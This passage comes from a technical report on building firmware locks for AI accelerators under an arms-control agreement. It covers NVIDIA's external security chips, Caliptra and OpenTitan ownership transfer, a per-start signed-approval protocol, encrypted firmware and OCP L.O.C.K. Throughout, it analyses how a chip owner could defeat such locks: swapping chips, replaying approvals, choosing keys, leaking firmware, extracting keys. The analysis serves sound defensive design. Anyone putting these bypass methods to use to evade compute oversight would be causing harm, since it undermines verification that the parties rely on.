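One forum user asked why NVIDIA had introduced an external chip when the FSP could already do the verifying. The engineer answered that the external chip controls the board's flash memory and authenticates updates to it, so NVIDIA also had it read and authenticate the contents at start-up. The chip also attests to its own firmware and to the contents of the flash, using a management connection separate from the one the GPU's driver uses. An administrator can therefore check the flash without going through the server's operating system.

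Most administrators would deal with the external chip only during updates. In NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for the DGX B200, a server with Blackwell GPUs, the administrator sends one package to the server's management controller, a small computer for remote administration. That package updates the VBIOS, the switch chips that connect the GPUs, a reprogrammable logic chip and the external security chips. NVIDIA can therefore change what the external chips do after a customer has bought the server.

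The engineer did not explain why the FSP repeats the check, but there are two likely reasons. Some boards have no external chip, so the FSP has to be able to verify firmware alone. On boards that do have one, an interposer could still swap the firmware on its way to the GPU. Google designs external security chips for its own servers, and Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) acknowledges this weakness in such chips.

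The engineer considers the external chip the more fundamental root of trust because it starts first and then starts everything else. This makes sense for a company defending its own servers. But when the owner is the adversary, starting first gives little protection, because the owner can remove the external chip. The FSP's boot ROM is harder to remove.

### What a replacement chip could control

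Suppose a treaty body removed the external chip and soldered its own module in its place, while NVIDIA kept all the signing keys. Nobody appears to have published such an attempt, so the likely results have to be inferred from the start-up sequence.

The module could keep the whole GPU from starting by withholding one small image, the FSP's firmware. Without it, the FSP could not verify the first mutable code, and the GSP would never start. The module could also reject updates that the parties had not agreed to, and keep its own list of acceptable versions, stricter than NVIDIA's. It could sign reports on the contents of the flash with a key that the parties had created together. These reports would be a useful independent check for a state that does not trust an American company's word about American chips.

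Like any module that controls only flash, the external chip could not stop an owner from soldering on a replacement. Nothing in the published sequence makes the FSP's boot ROM check which chip delivered the image. The engineer described the external chip as used "if present", which implies that some boards start without one, so the GPU would probably start from an ordinary flash chip too. NVIDIA may have a fuse setting that ties a GPU to its external chip, but it has not described one.

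The module also couldn't add rules to the GPU. If it changed even one bit of the FSP's firmware, for example to insert a request for permission, NVIDIA's signature would no longer match and the boot ROM would reject the image. Since the module would act only at start-up, it could stop a running GPU only if it could also reset the GPU or cut its power.

Fitting a different chip would also cause practical problems, because the server's management software is designed for NVIDIA's chip and certificates. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) states that all the company's external chips have certificates that lead back to an NVIDIA root, and that the company does not support attestation certificates from anyone else. The parties would have to write their own software to read the module's reports, and perhaps to make the rest of the server accept the module.

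It might be simpler to leave the existing chip in place and have NVIDIA sign new firmware for it that applies the agreed rules. This would avoid the soldering and keep the server's software working. The owner could still bypass the chip in the same way, though, because the FSP would still start on a genuine image from any source.

### What an inspector could read

An external chip that stays in place could still help inspectors. NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* lists 64 values that such a chip returns when a verifier asks for its state. The list applies to the switch tray, the part of a rack that holds the NVSwitch chips connecting its GPUs. The external chips there protect NVSwitch chips, management controllers, reprogrammable logic chips and x86 processors, but not GPUs. The list therefore shows what NVIDIA's external chips can report, but it doesn't establish that the chip beside an H100 reports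 the same values.

Of the 64 entries, 24 are unused. NVIDIA publishes expected values for 28 of the other 40, so an inspector can compare the reported values with them. It publishes none for the remaining 12, which hold values such as serial numbers and build dates.

| What the external chip reports | Entries | Has NVIDIA reference values? | What an inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own firmware: the running copy, both stored copies and their headers | 5 | Yes | Whether the chip runs a known NVIDIA release |
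| Its own fuses, keys and configuration | 6 | Yes | Whether someone has changed its keys, revocations or minimum version |
| The component's firmware: stored and booted copies, metadata and security version numbers | 8 | Yes | Which release the component started with, and whether another one is waiting in flash |
| The component's fuses and keys | 4 | Yes | Whether its rollback protection and keys are as NVIDIA expects |
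| Revocation mode | 1 | Yes | How the system is set to handle revocation |
| Report format, component type and device identifier | 3 | Yes | Which set of reference values to use |
| Serial number, versions, build dates, boot status and position | 11 | No | Which particular device this is and whether it started properly |
| Debug tokens | 2 | One of the two | Whether the chip has accepted a token that unlocks diagnostic functions |

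The external chip and the component it protects each have two firmware slots in flash, one active and one inactive. An update overwrites the inactive slot, which becomes the active one after a successful start. A background process then copies the new firmware into the other slot, which can take a few minutes. An inspector who reads the values during the copy would find two different versions even if no one has cheated, and should read them again before drawing conclusions.

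For rollback protection, the report contains only a hash of the fuses. If the hash matches the reference, the inspector knows the fuses are as NVIDIA expects. If it doesn't match, the inspector can't tell from the hash alone whether the owner's minimum version is too low or just newer than the reference. The component's security version numbers are easier to use because NVIDIA lists them as plain values.

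An inspector would also want to know whether the component is running the firmware described in the report. The external chip can only report on the firmware it read from flash, so its report would probably still match the reference if an interposer had supplied the component with different firmware. Inspecting the board or getting a report from the component itself would help.

The H100 produces its own report, which would be more useful for checking the GPU than anything on the switch-tray list. According to Gu and colleagues, this report also has 64 records, each with a hash of some part of the firmware or configuration. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud say these records cover, for example, the fuses for debug access and for revoking old code, the firmware from flash, the code from the driver, and the state of the firewalls that protect confidential mode. An inspector could use such a report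 to identify which GSP firmware the owner had loaded, which no chip on the flash connection could reveal.

At start-up, each GPU combines a secret in its fuses with measurements of certain firmware to derive the key that signs the report. A second key, unique to the device, certifies the first. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them have been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference files from another NVIDIA service. It therefore relies on NVIDIA for all three checks. A rival state could keep copies of the reference files and run the comparison itself, but it would still have to trust NVIDIA's claims about what the firmware behind a given hash does.

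### Rubin, AMD, Google and Huawei

NVIDIA has said less about how its newest generation, Rubin, starts. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts every connection between them and extends confidential computing to the whole rack. Encrypted connections would make it harder to spy on a customer's data or tamper with it in transit. But we can't tell from them which keys the GPU requires at start-up, and NVIDIA does not appear to have published the boot sequence. It is reasonable to expect something like the FSP, but an agreement covering Rubin would need NVIDIA to confirm it.

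Even less is public about AMD's Instinct accelerators. The Linux documentation describes the security processor that validates and loads firmware on AMD GPUs in general. AMD has also described a secure boot feature that permits only trusted and signed firmware and software, but in reference to its EPYC server CPUs. AMD does not seem to have published a step-by-step account of how an Instinct accelerator starts, or said where its firmware is stored or whether its boards have an external security chip. AMD backs Caliptra, but that doesn't show that any particular Instinct model contains it.

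Google has published a fuller account of its external chip than NVIDIA has. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes a small controller between a processor and its boot flash. At power-on, Titan holds the processor in reset while it tests its own memory and verifies its own firmware. It then verifies the processor's boot firmware, blocking access to the flash until the check succeeds, and only then releases the processor from reset. Titan also verifies every new image before writing it to flash.

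Titan would be a good model for manufacturing a module. During production, each chip generates its own secret and burns it into its fuses without revealing it to the machine that oversees this step. Google keeps the key for signing Titan's firmware offline, and several people have to cooperate to use it. States that distrust each other would want a similar arrangement, with the people drawn from both sides.

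It is less clear what protects Google's own AI accelerators, called TPUs. Google says Titan might be paired with machine-learning accelerators, among other processors, but doesn't list any models. Google Cloud also says Caliptra helps secure the firmware of chips such as TPUs. It calls Caliptra a root of trust for measurement, which suggests that these chips use something like the passive mode described earlier. If so, a TPU could prove to an inspector what it had loaded, but its Caliptra block would not need the module's approval to start.

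Huawei's Ascend accelerators are important for any agreement that includes China. The *Huawei Computing Infrastructure Security Technical White Paper* (Huawei, 2025) describes a protected mode in which an Ascend chip keeps model weights, user data and intermediate results away from malicious administrators. Huawei pairs Ascend accelerators with its Kunpeng CPUs in a platform that has "dual hardware RoTs" (roots of trust). This suggests that the accelerator has its own root of trust, but we can't tell from the phrase what that root of trust checks or whose keys it holds.

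Huawei gives more detail for the Kunpeng CPU. Its boot ROM checks the firmware's public key against a hash in the fuses, and the CPU then verifies a second certificate, which it uses to check the rest of the boot firmware. Huawei therefore knows how to build the kind of start-up process a lock needs. It may well have used it in Ascend too, but the Kunpeng documentation is not evidence that it has.

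## How could the module's signature be made a condition of starting?

The start-up sequences that accelerator vendors have published require only the vendor's signature. To add a second one, either a treaty body could sign each firmware release once, or the module could sign a fresh approval every time the chip starts. Signing each release is simpler, and existing designs support it, but it controls only which firmware the chip may run, while a fresh approval also controls when the chip may start.

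### A second signature on each release

Caliptra already supports this, since its boot ROM can check an owner's signature as well as the vendor's. According to CHIPS Alliance, each party signs the firmware's header twice, once with ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve scheme, and once with a scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The boot ROM verifies all four signatures and rejects the firmware if any fails. A roadmap from CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists owner authorisation as a feature of version 1.0, dated February 2024.

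In an arms-control setting, the treaty body would hold what Caliptra calls the owner key. If the vendor released firmware without a permission check, the treaty body could keep it off the chips by not signing it. This also works for updates to running firmware, because the ROM rejects any update whose owner key differs from the one used at the last cold start.

But the treaty body can use this veto only once per release. The signed header has no field for a nonce or a device identity. It has start and end dates from each signer, but the ROM copies them into the chip's identity certificates and does not reject firmware after its end date. A release that the treaty body signed last year will therefore start on every accelerator that accepts its key, whether or not the owner still has permission, until someone raises the minimum version in the fuses.

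If the treaty body uses the owner's slot, cloud companies also can't use it to control firmware as they want to. They could share the signing with the treaty body, or the chip could check a third signature, which would require a new boot ROM.

### Who sets the second key

The second signature adds little control if the accelerator's owner can choose the key. In CHIPS Alliance's design, Caliptra compares the owner key with a hash in the fuses unless that field is blank. If it is blank, the firmware still needs an owner's signature, but Caliptra accepts any key, so the company holding the chip could generate one and sign the firmware itself. An inspector could detect this because the chip's attestation covers both the owner key and whether its hash came from the fuses.

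Programming the fuse may not be enough either. In subsystem mode, a companion controller on the same die reads the hash from the fuses and passes it to Caliptra. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*, the controller does this only if the hash isn't zero, and a feature called device ownership transfer can override the hash. A lock would need a version of this ROM that omits the feature or restricts who can use it.

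The Open Compute Project's specification for that feature, by Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA, lets a buyer install a code key, which the chip uses to check the buyer's signature on firmware. In the volatile mode, a controller on the board sends the code key after power-on, and the chip loses it when the power goes off. Anyone who controls the board can cut the power and install a different key. Hillier and Zhang recommend this mode for companies that check a chip's attestation before giving it work. An owner training its own model could skip that check.

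The locked mode is more suitable. The chip keeps the code key and a separate locking key in permanent storage, and replacing the code key requires a signature from the locking key's holder. Neither the server nor the board's controller can change the code key alone.

A treaty body using the locked mode would still have to close several gaps:

- **First installation.** Nobody has to authorise the first key. Hillier and Zhang accept this risk because authorising every transfer would burden factories and cloud companies. The treaty body would have to install its key before delivery or with inspectors present.
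- **Unlocking.** Whoever locks the chip chooses what an unlock signature must cover: a random nonce, the device's fixed identifier, or a fixed value. With a fixed value, one leaked signature could unlock every chip that shares the locking key. The treaty body should choose the nonce.
- **Changing the code key.** The signature on this command covers only the new key, with no nonce or device identifier. If a chip followed the specification literally, an owner who had kept an old command could send it again and bring back a retired key.
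- **Repair.** The vendor can erase both keys with a signature of its own, so that it can rescue chips whose buyers have lost theirs. Vendors may let the buyer switch this override off when locking the chip, but don't have to.

Whether to leave the override on is a hard choice for an agreement. The override lets the vendor remove the lock, but without it a lost key can leave an expensive accelerator permanently useless.

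### OpenTitan's ownership transfer

OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, gives the party that locks the chip more protection from its maker than Caliptra does. According to documentation from Google's Open Se Cura project, the boot ROM contains the maker's public keys and uses them to check the next stage, ROM_EXT. ROM_EXT then checks the owner's code with the owner's key. The two parties sign different stages, whereas in Caliptra they sign the same firmware. If an accelerator worked like OpenTitan, a treaty body acting as the owner could run its own code without the vendor's agreement. Vendors would probably prefer Caliptra's arrangement.

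A transfer begins when the current owner signs an unlock command containing the chip's identification number and a 64-bit nonce. The chip will then accept settings signed by a new owner. The current owner can let anyone take ownership or name the only party that may. The new owner loads its firmware, restarts the chip and signs an activation command with a new nonce, after which the chip locks again. If the firmware fails to start, the chip returns to the previous owner's settings, and the new owner can try again. In OpenTitan, the chip also seals the settings with a code that only that chip can compute, so nobody can copy them to another chip.

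The maker can endorse a new owner, but according to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* it cannot unlock a chip that an owner has locked. This is the opposite of the Open Compute Project's repair override. However, the protection depends on ROM_EXT, which the maker signs, so the maker could probably still bypass the lock by signing a malicious version.

| Design | Who sets the second key | Who can replace it later | What happens if nobody sets it |
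|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's fuse field | Anyone the chip-maker authorises to program that fuse | Nobody, unless the companion controller overrides the fuse | Any second key works |
| Ownership transfer, volatile mode | The first controller to send a key after power-on | Anyone who can cut the power | The vendor's signature is enough |
| Ownership transfer, locked mode | The first party to install and lock a key | The holder of the locking key, or the vendor if the override is on | The vendor's signature is enough |
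| OpenTitan | A new owner, with the consent of the previous owner or the maker | The current owner, by unlocking the chip | The chip stays open to a new owner |

OpenTitan can also restrict a signature to particular devices. OpenTitan's *Manifest Format* describes selector bits in the signed file that determine which hardware values the ROM reads during verification. These can include parts of the device identity and the chip's life-cycle state. If a file signed for chip A is loaded on chip B, the ROM reads chip B's identity, computes a different result, and the signature check fails.

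With this feature, a treaty body could sign a release separately for each of 16,000 accelerators, which would be little work for a computer. It could then refuse the next release to one owner while giving it to another. But each signed file would still work on its own chip indefinitely, because nothing in it changes from one start to the next.

### A fresh approval at every start

To control each start, the module has to sign something new each time. The exchange could work like this:

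1. The accelerator's boot ROM copies the firmware into memory on the die that the owner cannot write to. It verifies the vendor's signature, checks the version number and computes the firmware's hash.
2. The ROM generates a nonce and sends the module a request. The request contains the nonce, the chip's identity, the firmware's hash and version, and the chip's state, such as whether its debug port is locked and its rollback protection is on.
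3. The module checks the request against its rules. If the rules permit the start, it adds an allowance, such as 30 days of running time, and signs the whole message.
4. The ROM compares every field except the allowance with its own values. It checks the module's public key against the hash in its fuses, then verifies the signature.
5. If everything matches, the ROM erases the nonce, stores the allowance where the owner cannot increase it, and starts the firmware. If anything is wrong, it runs nothing and waits for a valid approval.

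The approval is Sign(label, ID, n, state, H, v, a), where n is the nonce, H is the firmware's hash, v is its version and a is the allowance. The label marks the message as an approval to start.

The owner can read, copy, delay or reroute all of these messages without defeating the check, because the only secret is the module's private key. Lying in the request doesn't help either. For example, if the owner falsely reports that an open debug port is locked, the module may sign an approval for a chip with a locked port, but the ROM will compare the approval with the chip's real state and reject it.

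The chip doesn't strictly need to sign its request, but unsigned requests would let the owner fill the module's log with starts that never happened. The parties would want signed requests if they planned to use the log as evidence.

### What goes wrong without each field

Each part of the approval prevents a different kind of cheating, as removing one part at a time shows.

| Missing part | What could then happen |
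|---|---|
| Nonce | The owner records one approval and uses it at every later start |
| Chip identity | The owner gets approvals for unregistered accelerators by presenting them as a registered one |
| Firmware hash | The owner gets approval for the agreed release, then loads another release that the vendor has signed |
| Version | The owner presents an old release as a new one, if the module has no list of approved hashes |
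| State | The owner gets approval for a chip with an open debug port, then changes the firmware as it runs |
| Allowance | The chip runs until someone turns it off; if the allowance is sent unsigned, the owner writes in a larger one |
| Label | The owner passes off another message that the module has signed, such as a status report, as an approval |
| Module's signature | The owner writes the approval |
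| Vendor's signature on the firmware | Whoever controls the module can run code that the vendor has never seen |

The version is the easiest field to leave out. A hash identifies exactly one release, so a module with a complete list of approved hashes can identify the version from the hash. The field matters if the module applies a general rule, such as "version 12 or later", because the module then has to take the version from the request. The ROM can compare that version with the number in the signed firmware and reject the approval if the owner misstated it.

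The nonce has to be long as well as random. Suppose the module answers unsigned requests, and an owner sends it 1,000 made-up nonces a second. If nonces had 32 bits, the owner could collect approvals for all of them in 50 days. OpenTitan's nonces have 64 bits, so a year of collecting would cover only about one in 600 million, and the owner would have to restart the chip hundreds of millions of times to get a match. The 384-bit random number in Caliptra's debug exchange makes the attack impractical. Requiring signed requests or limiting the module's rate of replies would also prevent it.

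Another choice is how long a nonce lasts. In the exchange above, it disappears when the chip loses power. OpenTitan instead stores its ownership nonce and replaces it only after a command succeeds, so a signed command can arrive days later and still work. This would suit a site with no network connection, where someone carries the approval in by hand. But the chip would need memory that nobody can reset to an earlier state, so that the owner can't restore an old nonce.

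The chip's state can also change after the approval. CHIPS Alliance allows a locked production chip to open its debug port without a cold start, though Caliptra erases its secrets first. The accelerator would have to stop and request a new approval whenever a field the module signed was no longer true.

### How much of this Caliptra could already do

In Caliptra's debug exchange, the signed reply contains the device identity, the random number and a debug level from one to eight, which works much like an allowance. An approval to start would also need to contain the firmware's hash, the chip's state and a label.

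The debug reply is 7,500 bytes long, and nearly all of that is keys and signatures for the quantum-resistant scheme. Even a slow connection of 100,000 bits per second would carry a message that size in 0.6 seconds, so fresh approvals would add little to a data-centre server's start-up time.

The choice of signature scheme matters more than signature size. LMS, one of Caliptra's two quantum-resistant options, limits how many signatures each key can make. With the settings CHIPS Alliance chose, the limit is 2^15, or 32,768, and the owner gets one such key. This is plenty for signing firmware releases, but a module that approved 1,000 accelerators once a day would use up the key in 33 days. The other option, ML-DSA, has no such limit.

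CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra ROM also has commands that generate random numbers, compute hashes and verify signatures before any firmware loads. They were added for ownership transfer "or other flows". A chip-maker could use them to put most of the fresh-approval protocol in the companion controller's ROM. The controller would get a random number from Caliptra, send the request to the module, have Caliptra verify the reply, and only then tell Caliptra to load firmware.

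The approval is still difficult to tie to the firmware, because Caliptra hasn't loaded any at that point. The approval could instead name the owner key that must have signed the firmware. The companion controller could then install that key's hash with another existing command, and Caliptra should reject firmware signed with a different key. This would be less precise than naming one release, since the key may have signed several. No source describes such a design, and it would work only in new chips, because the companion controller's code is also in ROM.

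### Apple's personalised firmware

Apple has used a similar system on iPhones since 2009, and more than a billion of them are in use. When someone installs or restores the operating system, the phone sends Apple's signing server its unique chip identifier, a nonce and hashes of the software. If Apple still permits that version, the server signs an approval for that phone. Apple usually stops approving a version within weeks of releasing a newer one, and people then can't normally go back to it.

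Apple's experience with iPhones is a useful test because the person holding the phone is sometimes the adversary, as in arms control. Apple's first approvals to install software named the phone but had no nonce, so enthusiasts saved them while Apple was still issuing them and used them later to install old versions. Apple added a nonce in 2011, but saved approvals still worked on some phones whose owners had found a flaw that let them choose the nonce. An accelerator would therefore have to generate its nonce where neither the server nor any changeable firmware can influence it.

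Boot ROM flaws have been a more serious problem. In 2019 a security researcher published one that affected several generations of iPhone and let someone with physical access to the phone run unapproved code at start-up. Apple could fix the design of later chips but not the phones it had already sold. A similar flaw in an accelerator's ROM would let someone start the chip without the module's signature, however good the protocol was.

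Apple's system is also less demanding than the one an agreement would need. The phone needs a new approval only when it installs software. It can then restart for years without contacting Apple, so Apple can't switch it off by withholding approvals. Apple also makes the phone and sets the rules, whereas in an agreement between rival states, the vendor and the module's controllers may not trust each other.

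### Pairing accelerators with modules

The accelerator and the module must be paired before the first start, so that the accelerator accepts only that module's signature and the module approves only the accelerators on its list. The simplest method is to write a hash of the module's public key into the accelerator's fuses and add the accelerator's identity to the module's list. Inspectors from both sides could watch this at the factory or on delivery, then read back the hash and lock the fuse field.

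The parties could also give the accelerator a new identity. CHIPS Alliance recommends this for buyers who worry that someone copied the factory secret before delivery. The buyer has the chip burn new random bits into its fuses, and from the next restart the chip derives an extra identity key from both the factory secret and the new bits. If the parties did this jointly, a vendor that had kept the factory secret could not later impersonate the accelerator in signed requests. Caliptra has room for only two such additions, so the parties couldn't repeat this at every inspection.

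The module can be separate from the accelerator's board. Since the approvals are safe to send over a connection that the owner controls, one module could serve a server, a rack or a whole building. But then an approval doesn't show where the accelerator is. An owner could move a registered chip to a secret site and relay its requests to a module still at the declared site. Inspectors would have to check the location some other way, such as by counting the chips.

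### When a module breaks

An accelerator whose module breaks can keep running unless its allowance runs out, but it can't start again. If each of 16,000 accelerators has its own module and 1% of modules fail each year, 160 will fail each year, or about three a week. A chip that accepted only one module's key would be permanently unusable once that module failed.

One remedy is to let the accelerator accept a spare module. Caliptra's firmware format has room for only one owner key of each type, although CHIPS Alliance describes the owner field as a hash of a list of keys. The spare would therefore need a copy of the first module's private key, and each copy is one more that a thief could steal.

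Storing the hash of a root key in the fuses may be a better remedy. The parties would keep the root key offline and use it to sign a certificate for each module, naming the accelerators that the module may approve. The boot ROM would verify the certificate and then the approval. If a module broke, the parties would certify a replacement without changing the fuses. They would also need a way to retire the old certificate, such as a generation number that the chip compares with a minimum in its fuses, in case the owner had falsely reported the module broken and taken it to a laboratory.

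If a replacement module started with an empty record, an owner could use up an allowance, deliberately destroy the module and receive the same allowance again. The replacement should therefore start from the last record that the other parties hold and count the allowance for any unreported period as fully used. Until the replacement arrives, the accelerator could send its requests to a spare module elsewhere, if the spare has a certificate for that chip.

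The parties could also borrow OpenTitan's precaution against failed transfers and keep the old module's certificate valid until the accelerator has started once with the new one. In a planned replacement, when the old module still works, this would prevent a mistake in the new certificate from stopping the chip.

### Sending the firmware at each start

A module could also deliver the firmware. In Caliptra's subsystem mode, the chip can start without firmware stored in its own flash memory. A controller on the board sends the firmware at every cold start, a process CHIPS Alliance calls streaming boot.

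The chip first reports that it is ready for an image. The controller sends the image's size, then the image in blocks of up to 256 bytes, and then tells the chip to activate it. This first image is Caliptra's own firmware, and Caliptra's ROM verifies its signatures before starting it. That firmware then receives and checks the signed list of permitted firmware, followed by the companion controller's firmware. The companion controller fetches everything else, and Caliptra checks each image against the list.

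The board's management controller would normally send the firmware. If the module sent it instead, it could choose the release, log every start and send nothing when its rules forbade a start. The module would also handle far more of the firmware than NVIDIA's external security chip does.

Streaming alone does not make the accelerator depend on the module, because an owner could record the signed images once and send them from another controller. If the accelerator also required the module to sign a new nonce at each start, the recording would not be enough to start it. The module could send this signature over the same connection, just before the firmware. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the server's driver already sends most of the firmware at each start. It could pass along the signature too, because it could not forge one.

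## What does encrypting the firmware add?

Under key release, the vendor would encrypt the firmware and only the module could supply the key, so a recording of the firmware would be useless without the module. The boot ROM would not need to check a second signature, but both the key and the decrypted firmware would have to stay secret.

### How the module would release the key

Encrypting a large file for many chips usually takes two kinds of key. A content key encrypts the firmware, and a wrapping key encrypts the content key for a particular chip. *Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests* (Tschofenig, Housley and colleagues, 2025), a draft internet standard for updating small connected devices, describes this method. In its example, a wrapped 128-bit content key takes up 24 bytes. A vendor could therefore encrypt the firmware once and supply 10,000 chips with a total of 240 kilobytes of wrapped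 keys.

On an accelerator, each start could work like this:

1. The boot ROM generates a new pair of keys, signs the public key with the chip's identity key and sends it to the module.
2. The module checks that the signature comes from a registered chip. If its rules permit the start, it encrypts the content key with the new public key and sends it back.
3. The ROM recovers the content key and decrypts the firmware in memory on the die.
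4. The ROM verifies the vendor's signature and the version number, erases the keys and starts the firmware.

The module must check the chip's signature in step 2 because the owner could otherwise send their own public key and read the content key. The new key pair serves as a nonce, because the chip cannot decrypt a recorded reply after erasing the private key.

Tschofenig and colleagues also separate the author, who creates the firmware, from the distributor, which encrypts it for each device. In current practice, the distributor often signs the firmware again after encrypting it, which gives it full control over the devices. They recommend a format that lets the distributor change the encryption without being able to sign new code. A module should have the same restriction, so that someone who stole its keys could release existing firmware but not sign new code.

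### Why the chip must still check a signature

Encrypted firmware still needs to be signed, as Kelly states in the Open Compute Project's requirements. One reason is that an attacker can alter some encrypted files without the key. AES counter mode, a common cipher, produces a stream of random-looking bits and combines it with the firmware using XOR, which gives 1 only when two bits differ. If p is the original instruction and k is the matching part of the stream, the encrypted instruction is c = p ⊕ k. An owner who knows p and wants a different instruction q can replace c with c ⊕ p ⊕ q, which the chip decrypts to q.

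Authenticated encryption, such as AES-GCM, prevents this. It uses the secret key to compute a short tag over the encrypted file, and the chip rejects the file if the tag doesn't match. Microchip's *Encryption and Decryption* recommends such a tag because an attacker might otherwise find an important variable in the encrypted code and alter it until the device misbehaves.

But anyone who has the key can compute a valid tag, and the chip must have the key to decrypt the firmware. An owner who extracted the key could encrypt their own code and add a valid tag. A signature doesn't have this weakness, because the chip holds only the public key.

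Kelly therefore makes encryption optional and has the chip verify the signature after decrypting. Arm's *RSE image encryption* describes a root of trust whose firmware images are all signed and encrypted. Arm encrypts them in counter mode, partly because it lets a chip resume an interrupted update.

### Unencrypted images and leaked copies

The lock fails if the accelerator also accepts unencrypted firmware with a valid signature. An owner could then start the accelerator with a leaked copy, or with an old release that the vendor never encrypted. Kelly recommends a hardware setting that turns flash encryption permanently on or off. A treaty body would need to turn encryption on before delivery and check that it covers every path by which firmware can enter the chip, including the server's driver.

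The decrypted firmware also has to stay secret for as long as the agreement lasts. Petrie and Aarne warned that the owner needs only one copy, which one of the vendor's employees could supply. The owner might also copy it from the chip itself. On an H100, the GPU System Processor's main firmware sits in the GPU's memory while it runs. NVIDIA does not encrypt that memory, which it considers secure against "everyday physical attack tools", though a state laboratory has better tools. NVIDIA's existing protection stops anyone changing the loaded firmware, but a lock based on secrecy would also have to stop anyone reading it.

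A leaked copy could run even on a chip that rejects unencrypted firmware. Anyone can encrypt with the chip's public key, so the owner could encrypt the leaked copy with their own content key and wrap that key for the chip. The chip would decrypt the firmware, find the vendor's valid signature and start.

To prevent this, the chip has to check that the content key came from the module. The module could sign its reply, or the module and the chip could share a wrapping key that nobody else has. The vendor could also sign the encrypted file instead of the readable one, so that the owner would need the real content key and not just a copy of the firmware.

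Petrie and Aarne also mention the possibility of encrypting settings tuned to the individual accelerator. Settings leaked from one chip might then not work on another. The owner could still unlock every chip by obtaining the tuning procedure and using it to work out each chip's settings again.

### One key for all chips or one for each

Suppose an owner has 10,000 accelerators and an independent 0.1% chance of extracting the wrapping key from each. If all the chips share one key, the chance of extracting it from at least one chip is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%, and one success unlocks all 10,000. If each chip has its own key, the owner can expect to unlock 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 chips.

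An owner whose chips share a key could also stop as soon as one attempt worked. The chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts is 95%. Even if every attempt destroyed a chip, the owner would probably still have at least 7,000 left to unlock. With separate keys, there would be little point in destroying a chip to learn a key that worked only on that chip.

The independence assumption favors the defenders, because an owner who has succeeded once will probably do better on the next chip. If the method eventually worked every time, separate keys would no longer limit the loss to ten chips, but the owner would still have to repeat the work on every chip.

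Tschofenig and colleagues strongly discourage a wrapping key shared by all devices. One of their alternatives encrypts the firmware once and wraps the same content key separately for each device. In arms control, an owner who breaks one chip would then learn the content key for all of them. Whether the owner can use it on the other chips depends on how those chips receive keys.

| Arrangement, if chips reject unencrypted firmware | What one extracted key unlocks | Expected loss from 10,000 chips |
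|---|---|---|
| The same secret wrapping key in every chip | Every chip | Almost all |
| A secret wrapping key for each chip, shared only with the module | That chip | About 10 |
| A key pair for each chip, with no check on who sent the content key | Every chip | Almost all |
| A key pair for each chip, with the module's signature on each reply | That chip | About 10 |

The last arrangement is very close to a co-signature. The module signs a reply that works for only one start, and the chip checks the signature before running anything. The fresh-approval protocol gives the same control without requiring the firmware to be secret.

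### Encrypted firmware in NVIDIA's GPUs and Caliptra

NVIDIA lists encrypted firmware among its Turing and Ampere features but does not say there which firmware it encrypts, where the key is, or whether the GPU also accepts unencrypted images.

Gu and colleagues list no decryption key in the message the driver sends the H100 about the first mutable code at start-up. If that code is encrypted, the GPU must therefore already hold the key or be able to derive it. The same driver release serves many GPUs, so they probably share the key. Encryption would help hide the code from competitors and attackers, but it would not give a module any control, because the GPU can start without receiving a key from outside.

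Caliptra 2.1 comes closer to supporting a lock because its decryption key can come from outside the chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* describes how the chip's companion controller can start from encrypted firmware. Caliptra loads the firmware into the controller's memory and checks it against the signed list of permitted images. The controller's ROM then derives or imports a key and has Caliptra decrypt the firmware with AES-GCM and activate it. If an external module withheld the key, the controller would not start, and neither would any processor that depended on it for firmware.

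The controller's ROM determines whether this process is used. According to CHIPS Alliance, one command loads encrypted firmware and another loads ordinary firmware. A chip-maker building a lock would have to leave the ordinary command out of the ROM. It would also have to design a safe way to deliver the key, because an owner could record a key that crossed the board unencrypted.

Caliptra checks the firmware against the signed list before decrypting it, so the list probably contains a hash of the encrypted file. This would help a lock, because a leaked, readable copy would not match that hash. However, inspectors would need some way to show that the encrypted file contains the code they have read.

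### Outside keys for storage drives: OCP L.O.C.K.

The nearest open design in which outsiders hold the keys is for storage drives. The Open Compute Project (2025) specifies L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management), an extension to Caliptra. Microsoft developed L.O.C.K. with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. Cloud companies often destroy old drives because they don't trust the built-in erase functions. With L.O.C.K., they could make the data unreadable by destroying the keys, then reuse the drives.

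A self-encrypting drive uses a media key to encrypt everything it stores. L.O.C.K. protects that key with a secret S, which Caliptra computes from several others:

S = KDF(E, D, P₁, …, Pₙ)

Here E is a key held in the drive, D belongs to the owner of the data, and each P depends on an outside party. The key derivation function, KDF, mixes them so that nobody can compute S if one is missing. The Open Compute Project gives this example of the access process:

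1. The outside party obtains the drive's current public key and checks its certificate.
2. It encrypts its access key with that public key and sends it through the server, which cannot read it.
3. Caliptra uses the access key to unlock that party's P, then erases the access key.
4. Once every P is available, Caliptra can recover the media key and send it directly to the encryption hardware. The drive's own firmware never has access to it.

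The drive generates new key pairs at each reset, so an old recording of step 2 will not work.

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026) defines the commands a server uses for this purpose. Removing an outside party's condition makes the media key irrecoverable, so the data's owner can't drop that party and keep the data. Each party can also send a nonce to test whether its access key is still the right one, which would reveal whether someone had substituted another key during installation. A treaty body might want a similar test after pairing a module with an accelerator.

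L.O.C.K. also has a suitably demanding threat model. The Open Compute Project assumes an attacker as capable as a state, who may steal a drive, take it apart and run any firmware on it, and who may have the vendor's signing keys and all the design documents and code.

A drive is easier to protect with encryption than an accelerator because a thief wants the particular data on that drive, which differs from the data on other drives. Accelerator firmware is the same on thousands of chips, and the vendor keeps copies. The accelerator's owner wants computing power, not the firmware itself, so any firmware that makes the chip work would be good enough.

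The designs also differ in what happens after a factory reset. A drive can start again with new keys without involving anyone else, which is useful because the old data stays unreadable. If an accelerator's owner could do the same, they would have an accelerator that works without the module.

### Secret firmware and inspection

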